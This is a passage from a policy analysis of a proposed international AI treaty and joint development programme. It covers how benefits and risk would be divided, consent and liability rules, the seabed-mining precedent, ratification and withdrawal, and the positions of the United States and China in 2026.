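The figures also depend on how the treaty measures contribution and need. If it credited states for their computing power instead of their GDP, the United States could claim about $75 billion, based on its share of the world's top AI supercomputers. A higher poverty line would shift money from Malawi to India, where many people live just above $3 a day.

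In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. One of their reasons is that nobody chooses where to be born, which fits the population rule best. Another is that human rights include basic goods such as food, health care and education. This supports the need rule, but they accept that the argument weakens as people's needs are met, so it would not justify dividing an unlimited surplus by need. They also argue that inventions grow out of knowledge that people around the world have built up together, in which case the contribution rule credits only the latest contributors.

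Governments may care more about bargaining power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions the argument that everyone should share AI's benefits because everyone shares its risks, but points out that many agreements are closer to an exchange. Under the Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources, for example, countries roughly get paid for access to their plants and animals. A similar AI deal would pay states for restraint, so most of the money would go to countries that could otherwise build advanced AI. Malawi has little restraint to offer, so it would probably have to rely on moral arguments or on bargaining jointly with other poor countries.

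The treaty must also settle whether states that don't join receive any benefits. MAGIC, for example, would share benefits only among its members. This gives governments a reason to join, but denies people benefits because their government chose not to. One compromise would be to pay revenue only to members but give everyone the vaccines and other published discoveries.

Even if benefits are divided fairly between states, they can be divided unfairly within them. Malawi's share under the need rule would exceed a tenth of its GDP, so people would have reason to fight over who controls the payments. Dennis and colleagues mention cash transfers to individuals as an alternative, but outsiders would then decide how to allocate large sums within a country. The payments would also be small for most people. Twelve dollars would have bought less than three weeks of ChatGPT at the early 2025 price,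 so the programme might do more good by giving people access to its AI, which would require only chip time.

### Who hosts, and who consents?

States can choose a formula for dividing money, but not for dividing the risk of a global catastrophe. If a training run had a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be 8.2 million, including about 347,000 Americans, 1.5 million Indians and 22,000 Malawians. Under the contribution rule, the United States would get 26 per cent of the surplus and bear 4 per cent of the risk, while India would get 3.5 per cent of the surplus and bear 18 per cent of the risk. Of the four rules, only division by population would give each state the same share of the surplus as it bears of the risk.

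The country that hosts the facilities would not face much more risk from an escaped AI system than other countries, because the system would spread through computer networks and distance would not protect anyone. A nuclear power plant, by contrast, puts the people living near it in the most danger from an accident, which is a good reason to compensate them. The host would have other burdens, including heavy demand for electricity and a site that enemies might bomb in a war. It would also gain jobs, tax revenue and physical control of the machines. That control is so valuable that the host should probably accept extra restrictions instead of receiving extra money.

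It is harder to decide which states must consent to a dangerous training run. If every state had to approve, any one of 193 governments could stop the run, and some would sell their approval. If only the programme's council had to approve, states outside it would bear the risk without a vote. Existing law does little to protect those states. Draft articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001 would require a state planning a hazardous activity to assess the risk and to notify and consult countries that might be harmed, but would not let those countries veto the activity.

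A treaty could let the council approve ordinary runs but require much broader consent for the most dangerous ones, such as three quarters of all states, representing three quarters of the world's people. India and China have more than a third of the world's population between them, so they could block such a run together, but neither could alone. Nobody can measure the risk precisely, so it would be hard to decide which runs are dangerous enough to need this consent. The staff who want to start a run should therefore not classify it.

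Broad consent of this kind would still come from governments, many of which do not represent their people. Accepting a promise of money also should not count as consent to a risk of extinction, because a poor government might accept a danger for $500 million that it would refuse if it had other ways to pay its teachers.

### Who pays for harm across borders?

Some accidents would be serious but survivable. For example, a model could disable hospitals in another country or help a criminal empty that country's banks. Treaties on space and nuclear power offer two ways to pay for such damage.

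| | Space Liability Convention (1972) | Nuclear liability treaties (from 1960) |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The state or states that launched the object | The operator of the plant, normally through insurance, with public money as a supplement in some cases |
| Must the victim prove fault? | No, for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight; yes, for damage in space | No |
| Limit on compensation | None | Countries may generally cap what the operator owes |
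| How to claim | One government claims from another, and a commission can hear disputes | Usually in the courts of the country where the accident happened |

In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, mostly for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid three million in 1981. The convention has worked mainly as a basis for negotiation, because a commission's award is binding only if both governments have agreed to that.

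The nuclear treaties have serious gaps. The Soviet Union belonged to none of them when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid other countries nothing. The amounts they require can also be far too small. A 1997 protocol to the main worldwide treaty requires countries to make about $400 million available after an accident. Compensation for the Fukushima accident has passed ten trillion yen, well over a hundred times as much.

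Under the space convention, a victim of damage caused by an international organisation claims first from the organisation. If it doesn't pay within six months of the sum being settled, the victim can claim the full amount from any member that is party to the convention. For an AI programme, this rule would give members a strong reason to supervise dangerous work. It might also deter the richest members from joining, since victims would turn to them first if the programme didn't pay. The treaty could instead make each member guarantee the programme's debts in proportion to its share of the surplus, so a state receiving 26 per cent of the surplus would cover 26 per cent of any unpaid compensation.

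The nuclear treaties handle responsibility better by directing all claims to the operator, so a victim need not work out whether the builder, a supplier or an employee was at fault. Victims of harm involving AI would need similar help. A harmful act might involve the programme's model, another company's software and a user who lied to get round the safeguards, and a hospital in Malawi could hardly investigate all three.

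Liability cannot deal with a catastrophe that nobody survives, because nobody would be left to claim compensation, rule on claims or pay them. The threat of a lawsuit would not make the programme more careful beforehand either, since nobody expects to be sued after human extinction. Liability would also fall short in disasters that people survive, if the damage exceeded what the programme and its members could pay. If they could pay at most $1 trillion, a $100 trillion disaster would leave 99 per cent of the damage uncompensated and cost them no more than a $1 trillion disaster.

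The treaty could partly correct this by charging for near misses. If a system escaped and the staff contained it in time, the programme could pay a large penalty based on the harm the escape might have caused. This would give the programme a financial reason to be careful before a disaster that left no one able to collect damages. But it would also tempt the staff to hide near misses, and it would not help if a system's first failure was fatal. For the worst risks, states have to rely on refusing consent in advance.

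### The seabed: a strong sharing clause and what became of it

The Pacific seabed between Mexico and Hawaii is rich in nodules, potato-sized lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In the 1960s many people expected mining companies to make fortunes from them, and developing countries feared that the few states with the technology would take everything. In December 1968 the General Assembly set up a committee on the seabed and asked for a study of "appropriate international machinery" to develop it in the interest of mankind, according to the International Seabed Authority (2022).

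Under Articles 136 and 137 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed's resources are common heritage and all rights in them belong to mankind as a whole. The convention created the International Seabed Authority to act on mankind's behalf. It also gave the Authority its own mining company, the Enterprise, which was supposed to compete with private and state companies.

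Several rules would help the Enterprise to catch up:

- A company applying for a mining site had to propose an area big enough for two mines of equal value, and the Authority would reserve half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries.
- Companies had to sell the Enterprise their mining technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. Developing countries that mined a reserved area could make the same demand.
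- Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts.
- A ceiling on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the convention. He objected to the compulsory transfer of technology, the limits on production, America's lack of influence over the Authority's decisions, and a procedure that could impose later amendments on the United States without its consent. Britain and West Germany did not sign either. By 1993 enough states had ratified the convention to bring it into force the following year, but almost all of them were developing countries, and the mining regime was set to begin without the countries that had the money and technology to mine.

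Negotiators therefore rewrote the deal before it took effect. The International Seabed Authority (2002) says that only these "significant changes" made it possible to settle the differences. The General Assembly adopted the new agreement in July 1994, and its terms prevail wherever they conflict with the original ones. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI of the UNCLOS* states that the article on compulsory technology transfer "shall not apply". The Enterprise and developing countries must instead try to get technology on the open market or through joint ventures, and governments promise only to promote cooperation. The agreement also removed the production ceiling and requires mining to follow "sound commercial principles". States no longer have to finance the Enterprise, which must start with joint ventures. The agreement kept the common heritage principle,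 the Authority and the reserved areas.

Germany and Britain then joined, and the convention now has 172 parties. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement but has never joined the convention. Since 2001 the Authority has approved 32 contracts to explore the seabed, but no company has asked it for permission to start commercial mining. The Enterprise has never operated a mine. Nobody mines the deep seabed commercially, so there are no mining royalties to share.

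### American mining outside the Authority

The United States has its own seabed mining law, which Congress passed in 1980 as a temporary measure until states agreed on a convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under it. According to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration issued a rule in January 2026 that lets an American company apply for exploration and commercial mining at the same time. The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day for an area of about 65,000 square kilometres. Part of it overlaps areas that the firm's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga are exploring under contracts with the Authority.

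In September conservation groups sued NOAA for advancing the application without publishing the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, as Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports.

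At least six other companies have applied since the president's order. Alberts and Alegría found in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that American claims and applications in the main nodule zone cover about half as much seabed as the Authority's contracts there. Some of the American areas overlap with those reserved for developing countries. NOAA holds that mining the international seabed is a freedom of the high seas, which states may exercise with reasonable regard for others. The Authority, the European Commission and some Chinese authorities dispute this.

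### What the seabed suggests for AI

The history suggests that states with a technological lead will resist a duty to hand it over. Britain and Germany joined only after that duty was dropped. But the negotiators changed many other terms at the same time, the Cold War had ended, and low metal prices had made seabed mining seem much less urgent. It is therefore hard to tell how much technology transfer mattered by itself.

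The 1994 Agreement weakened the terms to meet most of the American objections, but the United States, the state most able to act alone, still did not join. Developing countries gave up much of what they had won in 1982 without securing its membership. In an AI treaty, they should make any such concession conditional on the leading states ratifying.

In 1982, the leading states argued over seabed mining profits that never came, so the seabed precedent doesn't show whether they would share a resource that already makes money. AI companies already earn large revenues, so the leading states would have more to lose by sharing than they did with the seabed, and the other states would have more to gain.

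Compulsory technology transfer would be as dangerous for AI as Intelsat's rule on sharing inventions would be, even if the leading states accepted it. Poor countries would do better to ask for money, access and a say in decisions, all of which the programme could provide without revealing its training methods.

The American claims to reserved areas show that a promised share is worth little if a powerful outsider doesn't recognise it. They also show that temporary measures can last, since Congress intended the law that is now the basis for mining outside the convention as a stopgap. An AI treaty could reduce this danger by collecting some of the money when states join, instead of promising poor countries a share of future profits. A leading state that later left could stop paying, but it could not take back what the fund had already spent. However, this would make joining more expensive while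 the leading states were still deciding whether to join.

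## Could a treaty be ratified by every UN member state?

Universal ratification has happened, but it is rare and slow. All 193 UN members belong to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which took 22 years to reach universal membership. A treaty that stopped states from developing advanced AI themselves would probably require the strongest of them to sacrifice far more than they did by giving up those chemicals. However, the moratorium could work without most states. It needs the ones that could build advanced AI outside the programme, and they have the most to lose by joining.

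### Getting in and getting out

UN membership doesn't oblige a state to accept any treaty. In the United States, a treaty needs two thirds of the votes in the Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. In 1999, the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

American presidents can avoid the two-thirds rule in two ways. Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary law, as it did in 1945 when the United States joined the International Monetary Fund. A president can also accept some agreements alone, as Barack Obama did with the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016. A later president can easily end a commitment that a president made alone. *So long, Paris* (Schonhardt, 2026) reports that the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time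 on 27 January 2026, and that no other country has left it.

Senate approval gives only limited protection against a later withdrawal. The Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992, and the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it (Carbon Brief, *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*). On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 treaties and organisations (WRI, *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC*, 2026), including the convention. Scientific American reported that the order followed a review of which ones were "contrary to the interests of the United States". The United Nations (2026) recorded the formal notice of withdrawal from the convention on 27 February, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. The United States also left the World Health Organization in January 2026 and is due to leave UNESCO at the end of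 December.

The US Constitution does not specify who may end a treaty. Presidents have done it alone, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether they may. A president might therefore be able to withdraw from an AI treaty without the Senate's consent, even if joining it took the votes of 67 senators.

States can also weaken a treaty as they join it by making reservations, which exclude or change some of their duties. International law allows a reservation unless the treaty forbids it or it would defeat the treaty's purpose. Saudi Arabia joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child with a reservation to every article that conflicts with Islamic law. A moratorium would have to forbid reservations, as the Montreal Protocol, the climate convention and the test ban do. Otherwise a state could ratify it and exempt its own army. Even then, states can attach declarations about how they read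 the text. When it ratified the climate convention, Cuba declared that it would settle disputes only through diplomatic negotiation, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*.

Most treaties let members leave after a notice period. Finke proposes four months for a treaty limiting AI, which is shorter than the period in roughly 70 per cent of the 86 agreements in a survey he cites. Members might be able to leave even if the treaty had no exit clause. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining duties. Finke thinks this could apply if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.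 But drafters have already foreseen that danger, so a member would have a weak case for leaving on this ground.

### How many ratifications should start the treaty?

A treaty can take effect quickly if it needs only a fixed number of ratifications. The Convention on the Rights of the Child opened for signature in January 1990 and took effect that September, after 20 ratifications, according to the United Nations' *Status of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1996). This would be a poor rule by itself for a moratorium, because 20 states without large data centres could bring it into force without changing anything.

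Drafters can instead name the states that must ratify. The test ban treaty names 44, which took part in the Conference on Disarmament in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors, as CTBTO's *Russian Federation Ratifies Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Any of the 44 can keep the treaty out of force by not ratifying it. India is one of them, although it opposed the text and blocked its adoption at the conference. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, where 158 states voted for it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026). The vote allowed the treaty to be adopted and opened for signature, but it still needs India's ratification to enter into force.

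Requiring every state to ratify makes the treaty far less likely to take effect. Suppose each of the 193 UN members has a 99 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them ratify is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14 per cent. The real chance is probably lower, because the last few governments could each demand concessions in return for ratifying.

A better rule might count the ratifying states' share of computing power. The Montreal Protocol had a similar rule. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 states or regional organisations that together accounted for two thirds of the world's use of the controlled chemicals in 1986. By the UN scientific panel's figures, the United States has 75 per cent of computing power and China has 15 per cent. The United States could therefore meet a two-thirds threshold alone, and the treaty could take effect without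 China. Both countries would be indispensable only if the threshold were above 85 per cent.

That would give both a veto, and states use vetoes to bargain. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for industrialised countries, needed ratification by states responsible for 55 per cent of those countries' 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to ratify it, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

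### The record of five treaties

Near-universal membership in this table means 90 per cent of today's UN members, or 174 states. Both periods run from the date the treaty opened for signature.

| Treaty | Condition for starting | Years until it took effect | Years until near-universal membership | Missing or departing states | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 ratifications covering two thirds of consumption | 1.3 | About 14 | None | Substitutes, payments to poorer countries and trade restrictions made joining attractive |
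| UN climate convention (1992) | 50 ratifications | 1.8 | About 7 | United States, from February 2027 | The Trump administration considers membership against American interests |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child (opened 1990) | 20 ratifications | 0.6 | About 5 | United States | No president has sent it to the Senate, where opponents say it threatens parents' rights |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three named states and 40 others | 1.7 | About 27 | India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | India, Israel and Pakistan did not want to give up nuclear weapons; North Korea built them |
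| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | About 26 | Nine of the 44, including the United States, China and Russia | Most want to keep the option of testing, and several wait for a rival to ratify |

vLex's *Convention on the Rights of the Child* reproduces the UN's register of treaties, which lists 196 parties to that convention. Only the ozone treaties combine complete membership with costly duties. *Treaties and Decisions*, a page from the UN's ozone secretariat, calls them the first in UN history to achieve universal ratification. The conventions on climate and children's rights, which gained parties fastest, were relatively undemanding. The climate convention set no binding limit on any country's emissions, and the committee that monitors children's rights can criticise a government but not punish it.

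The states that mattered most to treaties restricting weapons were often the last to join. France and China already had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, but neither joined until 1992. The test ban treaty has 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, but seven of the world's nine nuclear-armed states have not ratified it.

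Decades of diplomacy have not brought the nuclear test ban treaty into force. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* lists 13 conferences that states held between 1999 and 2023 to help achieve this. Russia then cancelled its ratification in November 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law Revoking Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2023). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) still listed the treaty as not in force in April 2026.

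But the test ban has been useful without entering into force. The signatories set up a preparatory organisation in November 1996, which has since built a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions. States could similarly register chips and train inspectors while they waited for the last ratifications of an AI treaty.

### Why a state might want a treaty and still stay out

In the 1990s, Scott Barrett asked which treaties would be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. In the simplest version of the theory, all states are alike, and each decides whether to contribute to a public good.

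Suppose that contributing costs a state 3.5 and gives every state a benefit of 1, including those outside the treaty. A state acting alone would lose 2.5, so it does nothing. If the treaty has k members and they all contribute, each member gains k − 3.5 and each outsider gains k. The members contribute only if doing so leaves them better off as a group.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that left would get | Result |
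|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | Contributing isn't worthwhile |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0, because the other three would stop | Nobody leaves |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4, because the other four would continue | A member gains by leaving |
| 193 | 189.5 | 192, because the others would continue | A member gains by leaving |

A treaty with four members is therefore stable. A fifth state does better by staying out, because it gets 4 without contributing but only 1.5 as a member. With 193 states, the four members get 0.5 each and the 189 outsiders get 4 each, for a total of 758. If every state contributed, the total would be about 36,600, so the stable treaty achieves only 2 per cent of the possible total.

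More states would join if each contribution helped the others less. If a contribution gave every state 0.1 instead of 1, a group would need 36 members before contributing was worthwhile. Each member would then be indispensable, because the other 35 would gain nothing by continuing to contribute if it left. Barrett found that large treaties of this kind tend to be stable only when they achieve little for each member. The climate convention fits this pattern fairly well.

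But states differ enormously in how much they have at stake in AI. Malawi would lose almost nothing under a moratorium, since it has no advanced AI to give up. Most UN members are in a similar position, so they have little reason to free-ride on the moratorium, though they might free-ride on the programme's budget. The theory is more worrying when applied to the few states that would give up a lead or a large industry.

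### Payments, trade and an all-or-nothing clause

Members can pay an outsider to join. In the example, the fifth state needs 2.5 to make joining as good as staying out. Its contribution is worth 1 to each of the four members, or 4 in total, so they could pay it 3 between them and everyone would gain. But each of the four would rather be the state that gets paid. Payments therefore work best if the payers have a much larger stake than the others and can't pretend otherwise. Rich countries were such payers in the ozone treaties. In 1990 they agreed to create a fund for developing countries' costs, and China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

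Trade restrictions make staying out more expensive. The International Trade Centre's *Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* notes that the ozone treaties require states to close their borders to harmful substances and devices containing them. The Montreal Protocol also restricts trade with countries outside it. Suppose in the example that members stop trading with outsiders, and that each lost trading partner costs a state 0.05. If 50 other states are members, a state that stays out loses 2.5 in trade. Joining would cost it 9.6, made up of 7.1 in lost trade with the other 142 states and a net 2.5 for its contribution, so it stays out. If 150 others are members, staying out costs it 7.5 and joining only 4.6, so it joins.

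Every state wants to join once the treaty has more than 121 other members, but with fewer, the treaty tends to shrink to a small group. If a minimum-participation clause delayed the treaty and its trade restrictions until 130 states had ratified, no state would risk being one of a few members cut off from most of the world. An AI treaty might need fewer members to reach the point where every state wants to join, because only a few countries supply advanced chips. But cutting off chips would do little to persuade the United States, whose companies design most of them.

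Drafters could go further and require all 193 states to ratify before the treaty takes effect. In theory, all would ratify, because a single refusal would stop the treaty and each state would be choosing between a payoff of 189.5 as a member and nothing.

But the others may not carry out the threat. If 192 states had ratified and one refused, each of the 192 would get 188.5 by agreeing to go ahead anyway and nothing by giving up. They would almost certainly go ahead, and the state that refused would get 192 without contributing. Any state that expects this has a reason to refuse. The same reasoning applies to each further state until the group is back to four.

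The threat to resume development if one state leaves is easier to believe if an incomplete treaty is worthless. Suppose that only five states can build advanced AI, and that each loses 3.5 by stopping but gains 5 if all five stop. Each is then 1.5 better off with a complete treaty. If one state continued, the other four would each lose 3.5 by holding back and gain nothing, so they would resume development. The fifth state would then end up with nothing instead of 1.5, which gives it a reason to stay in.

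This is the best theoretical case for making the moratorium depend on every capable state, but it has weaknesses. If each state expects the others to cheat, none of them stops, and that outcome is stable too. A state that expects to win the race might value winning at more than 1.5. And if the other four feared a catastrophe so much that each would lose 5 by resuming, they would rather hold back and lose 3.5, so their threat to resume would be a bluff. Reliable inspections can reduce the fear of cheating but can't make that threat believable.

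### Five routes to wide membership

A framework convention would leave the moratorium and the programme to later protocols. States might agree to the easy commitments and stop there. Scholefield and colleagues report that the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas advised listing the protocols in advance, with dates for negotiating them, so that the convention doesn't become too vague. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, is open to countries outside Europe, but each party can decide how to apply it to private companies, according to CIGI. An AI moratorium with that freedom would be nearly useless, since private companies build most of the leading models. CIGI expects that reaching an agreement in time would be extremely challenging even with a flexible framework.

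The moratorium could also begin with a core group of states. After five years of intermittent talks, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in July 1963 to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They signed the treaty on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October. More than 100 other states eventually joined, but France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Radioactive fallout still decreased greatly, because the two biggest testers had stopped their atmospheric tests. A partial moratorium on AI might achieve much less, since one developer outside it could still cause a global catastrophe.

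Finke's core of China and the NATO countries would have 33 members. He expects them to press other governments to sign, because the risks affect everyone, and thinks every state able to host the development of the most advanced AI would probably join. That seems plausible for countries that depend on imported chips. A core without China, such as Forethought's coalition of democracies, would still have to persuade China, the strongest outsider, to join.

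Access to the programme could reward states for joining. Members can withhold access from outsiders, unlike the benefits of a safer world, so it changes the calculation in Barrett's model. If access were worth more than 2.5 to the fifth state, that state would join. Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives for an AI agreement. They cite a 2022 study that found treaties more effective when they deal with trade or finance and include enforcement. They also describe a scheme in which an international body would certify countries that enforce safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. If the United States and China both took part, other states would have a strong reason to join.

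Neither reward is likely to persuade those two countries to join, because they already have advanced AI. Each might join if the other credibly committed to halting its own development, or to share the cost and the danger. Other states would care less about access while they could still buy AI from American or Chinese companies, so the offer would be much more attractive to them once the moratorium had started.

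Scholefield and colleagues propose a more modest "conditional" treaty, in which the condition is that developers pass audits. A state's duties would not depend on how many others joined, although the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. It would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. States could keep their AI companies, which should make the treaty easier to ratify than one that transferred them to a single programme.

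The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues is an incomplete route to a single international programme. It would not exempt an international laboratory from its rules or give anyone the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. It could still help by giving governments practice in auditing models and tracking chips, and a failed audit might convince them that companies shouldn't develop advanced AI. Scholefield and colleagues concede that even their treaty may require the public and policymakers to see the risk differently, and that people may respond only to evidence of actual harm. They therefore want companies to report incidents.

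A UN Security Council resolution is the only route that needs no ratifications, because the Council can already bind every UN member. In Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, the Council required every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state actors, and to control related materials. The resolution bound India, Israel and Pakistan, although they had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

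AI companies are also non-state actors, so a resolution like Resolution 1540 could order all governments to stop private training runs outside the programme if the Security Council found that such runs threatened international peace. It would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China or the other three permanent members. Resolution 1540 did not restrict states' own weapons. An AI resolution with the same limit would let armies continue their own training runs, and the permanent members could veto any resolution that restricted their armies.

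Many governments would resent new worldwide duties written by the 15 members of the Security Council. Some objected to Resolution 1540 for that reason, and many were slow to pass the laws it required. The Council also couldn't make parliaments pay for the programme. A resolution would work best after the leading AI powers had agreed, as a quick way to extend the duties to countries that hadn't ratified the treaty.

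### How long would each route take?

Finke puts the leading American models about seven months ahead of China's in 2026. Developers can build a leading data centre in as little as four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt centre would take twelve. They can therefore add a lot of computing power while parliaments debate a treaty. The compute needed for a given ability may also fall by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume.

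The table applies that rate to the closest precedents. It leaves out most of the years states spent negotiating the texts, so it makes the treaties look faster than they were.

| Route | Precedent | Time until a binding rule | Fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core group | Atmospheric test ban, from signature to entry into force | 2 months | About a fifth |
| Security Council resolution | Resolution 1540, from President Bush's proposal at the UN to adoption | 7 months | About half |
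| Treaty open to all, started by named powers and 40 others | Non-Proliferation Treaty, from signature to entry into force | 20 months | To about a sixth |
| Framework convention, then a protocol | Ozone convention (1985) to the Montreal Protocol's entry into force | Just under 4 years | To about a sixtieth |
| Framework convention, then a protocol, with a long dispute | Climate convention (1992) to the Kyoto Protocol's entry into force | Nearly 13 years | To less than a millionth, if the trend lasted |

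The table has no separate rows for access rewards and audits because drafters could add either to any of these routes. Christoph's plan for IAIGO allows five to seven years to set up the organisation, which would fall between the times for the two framework conventions.

The last row assumes that the trend continues, and nobody knows whether it will last that long, but even the shorter periods are worrying. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took nearly three times as long to enter into force as China would need to match today's leading American models. With a similar delay, a compute limit set at signing would be about six times too loose by the time it took effect.

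One remedy is provisional application, where states start following a treaty before they have ratified it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governed much of world trade after 1947, applied provisionally for almost half a century. The leading AI powers could halt their largest training runs on the day they signed and ratify later. Any of them could end this arrangement quickly, and some countries' laws limit what a government may do before parliament agrees. Provisional application would still be much safer than letting companies race to finish models the treaty would forbid before it takes effect.

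### Which states does the programme need?

The programme needs every state able to build advanced AI to take part, but it does not need every UN member. A treaty can have many ratifications and still fail if key states are missing. More than 170 states have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it has not entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

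The states counted as "able to build" advanced AI should include those that could host foreign developers. A fixed list like the test ban's might miss these states. The treaty could instead apply its entry and trade conditions to any state with computing power above a set threshold, and update the figures every few months.

Universal UN ratification would also leave out Taiwan, which has no seat at the UN. China could ratify and claim to act for Taiwan, but it doesn't control the chip factories there. Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol on ozone dealt with a similar problem by letting members trade with any non-member that could show it followed the rules, and Taiwan did follow them. Such a clause in the AI treaty would give Taiwan's chip makers a strong commercial reason to cooperate, and it wouldn't require settling Taiwan's legal status.

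Wider ratification would give a say to more of the governments whose people bear the risk. It would also give poor countries a firmer right to a share of the benefits than they would have as recipients of aid. These are strong reasons to open membership to every state from the first day, but they don't justify delaying the moratorium until every state has ratified.

As training gets cheaper, more states will be able to break the moratorium, and they will have more to give up by joining. The programme should therefore recruit them early, while they would give up almost nothing and gain a great deal from access to its models.

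## Which governments would accept such a treaty?

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have offered to move its most advanced AI work into an internationally owned programme. Many governments want safety tests, common standards and perhaps an international inspectorate, but companies and national projects would still build AI under these measures. The United States rejects global governance of AI altogether. China supports it, but its proposals leave Chinese developers under Chinese control.

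### The United States

President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). He also told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). At the Security Council that month, the American representative opposed global governance of AI development and objected to shifting responsibility to international organisations.

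After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Any moratorium would need these two governments to agree first, so the dialogue may be more useful than another UN resolution. But it commits neither government to stop anything, and the other 191 UN members have no part in it.

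The United States can also use export controls to cut off foreign users' access to American AI models. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its leading models for all users after an American export-control decision. The Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament on 31 August that Dutch and European users had suddenly lost access, and that Europe had no say in the decision and no way to appeal it. The United States would lose this power under a programme open to every state, which gives other countries a reason to want such a programme and the United States a reason to refuse it.

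The United States would give up much less in Forethought's proposed coalition, where it would have 52 per cent of the votes and day-to-day control, than in a UN programme. The present administration might still reject it, because Trump objected to international schemes in general and a country that expects to win the AI race alone has little reason to give others even 48 per cent of the votes.

### China and Russia

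China's public position is almost the reverse. At the Security Council in September 2026, its representatives called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, CNews reports. Ambassador Fu Cong said the opposing view was helping some major powers try to keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

China has promoted UN cooperation on AI for some years. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with the support of about 140 countries, including the United States. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. That November Xi Jinping told Asian and Pacific leaders that the organisation could help to make AI a public good for the international community.

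The organisation that China described in 2025 would coordinate rules and spread access to AI. China's language sounds close to that of a treaty for a joint programme, but the organisation would not own the leading models or stop anyone from training others. None of these proposals would put Chinese companies' data centres under international control, and China has made no known public offer to do that.

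China also gives up less by supporting global rules than the United States would, because a country in second place gains if the leader has to slow down or share. The Soviet proposal of 1946 on atomic weapons appealed to Moscow for the same reason. A better test of China's position would be whether it accepted foreign inspectors in its data centres, or a limit on its training runs that took effect at the same time as an American one.

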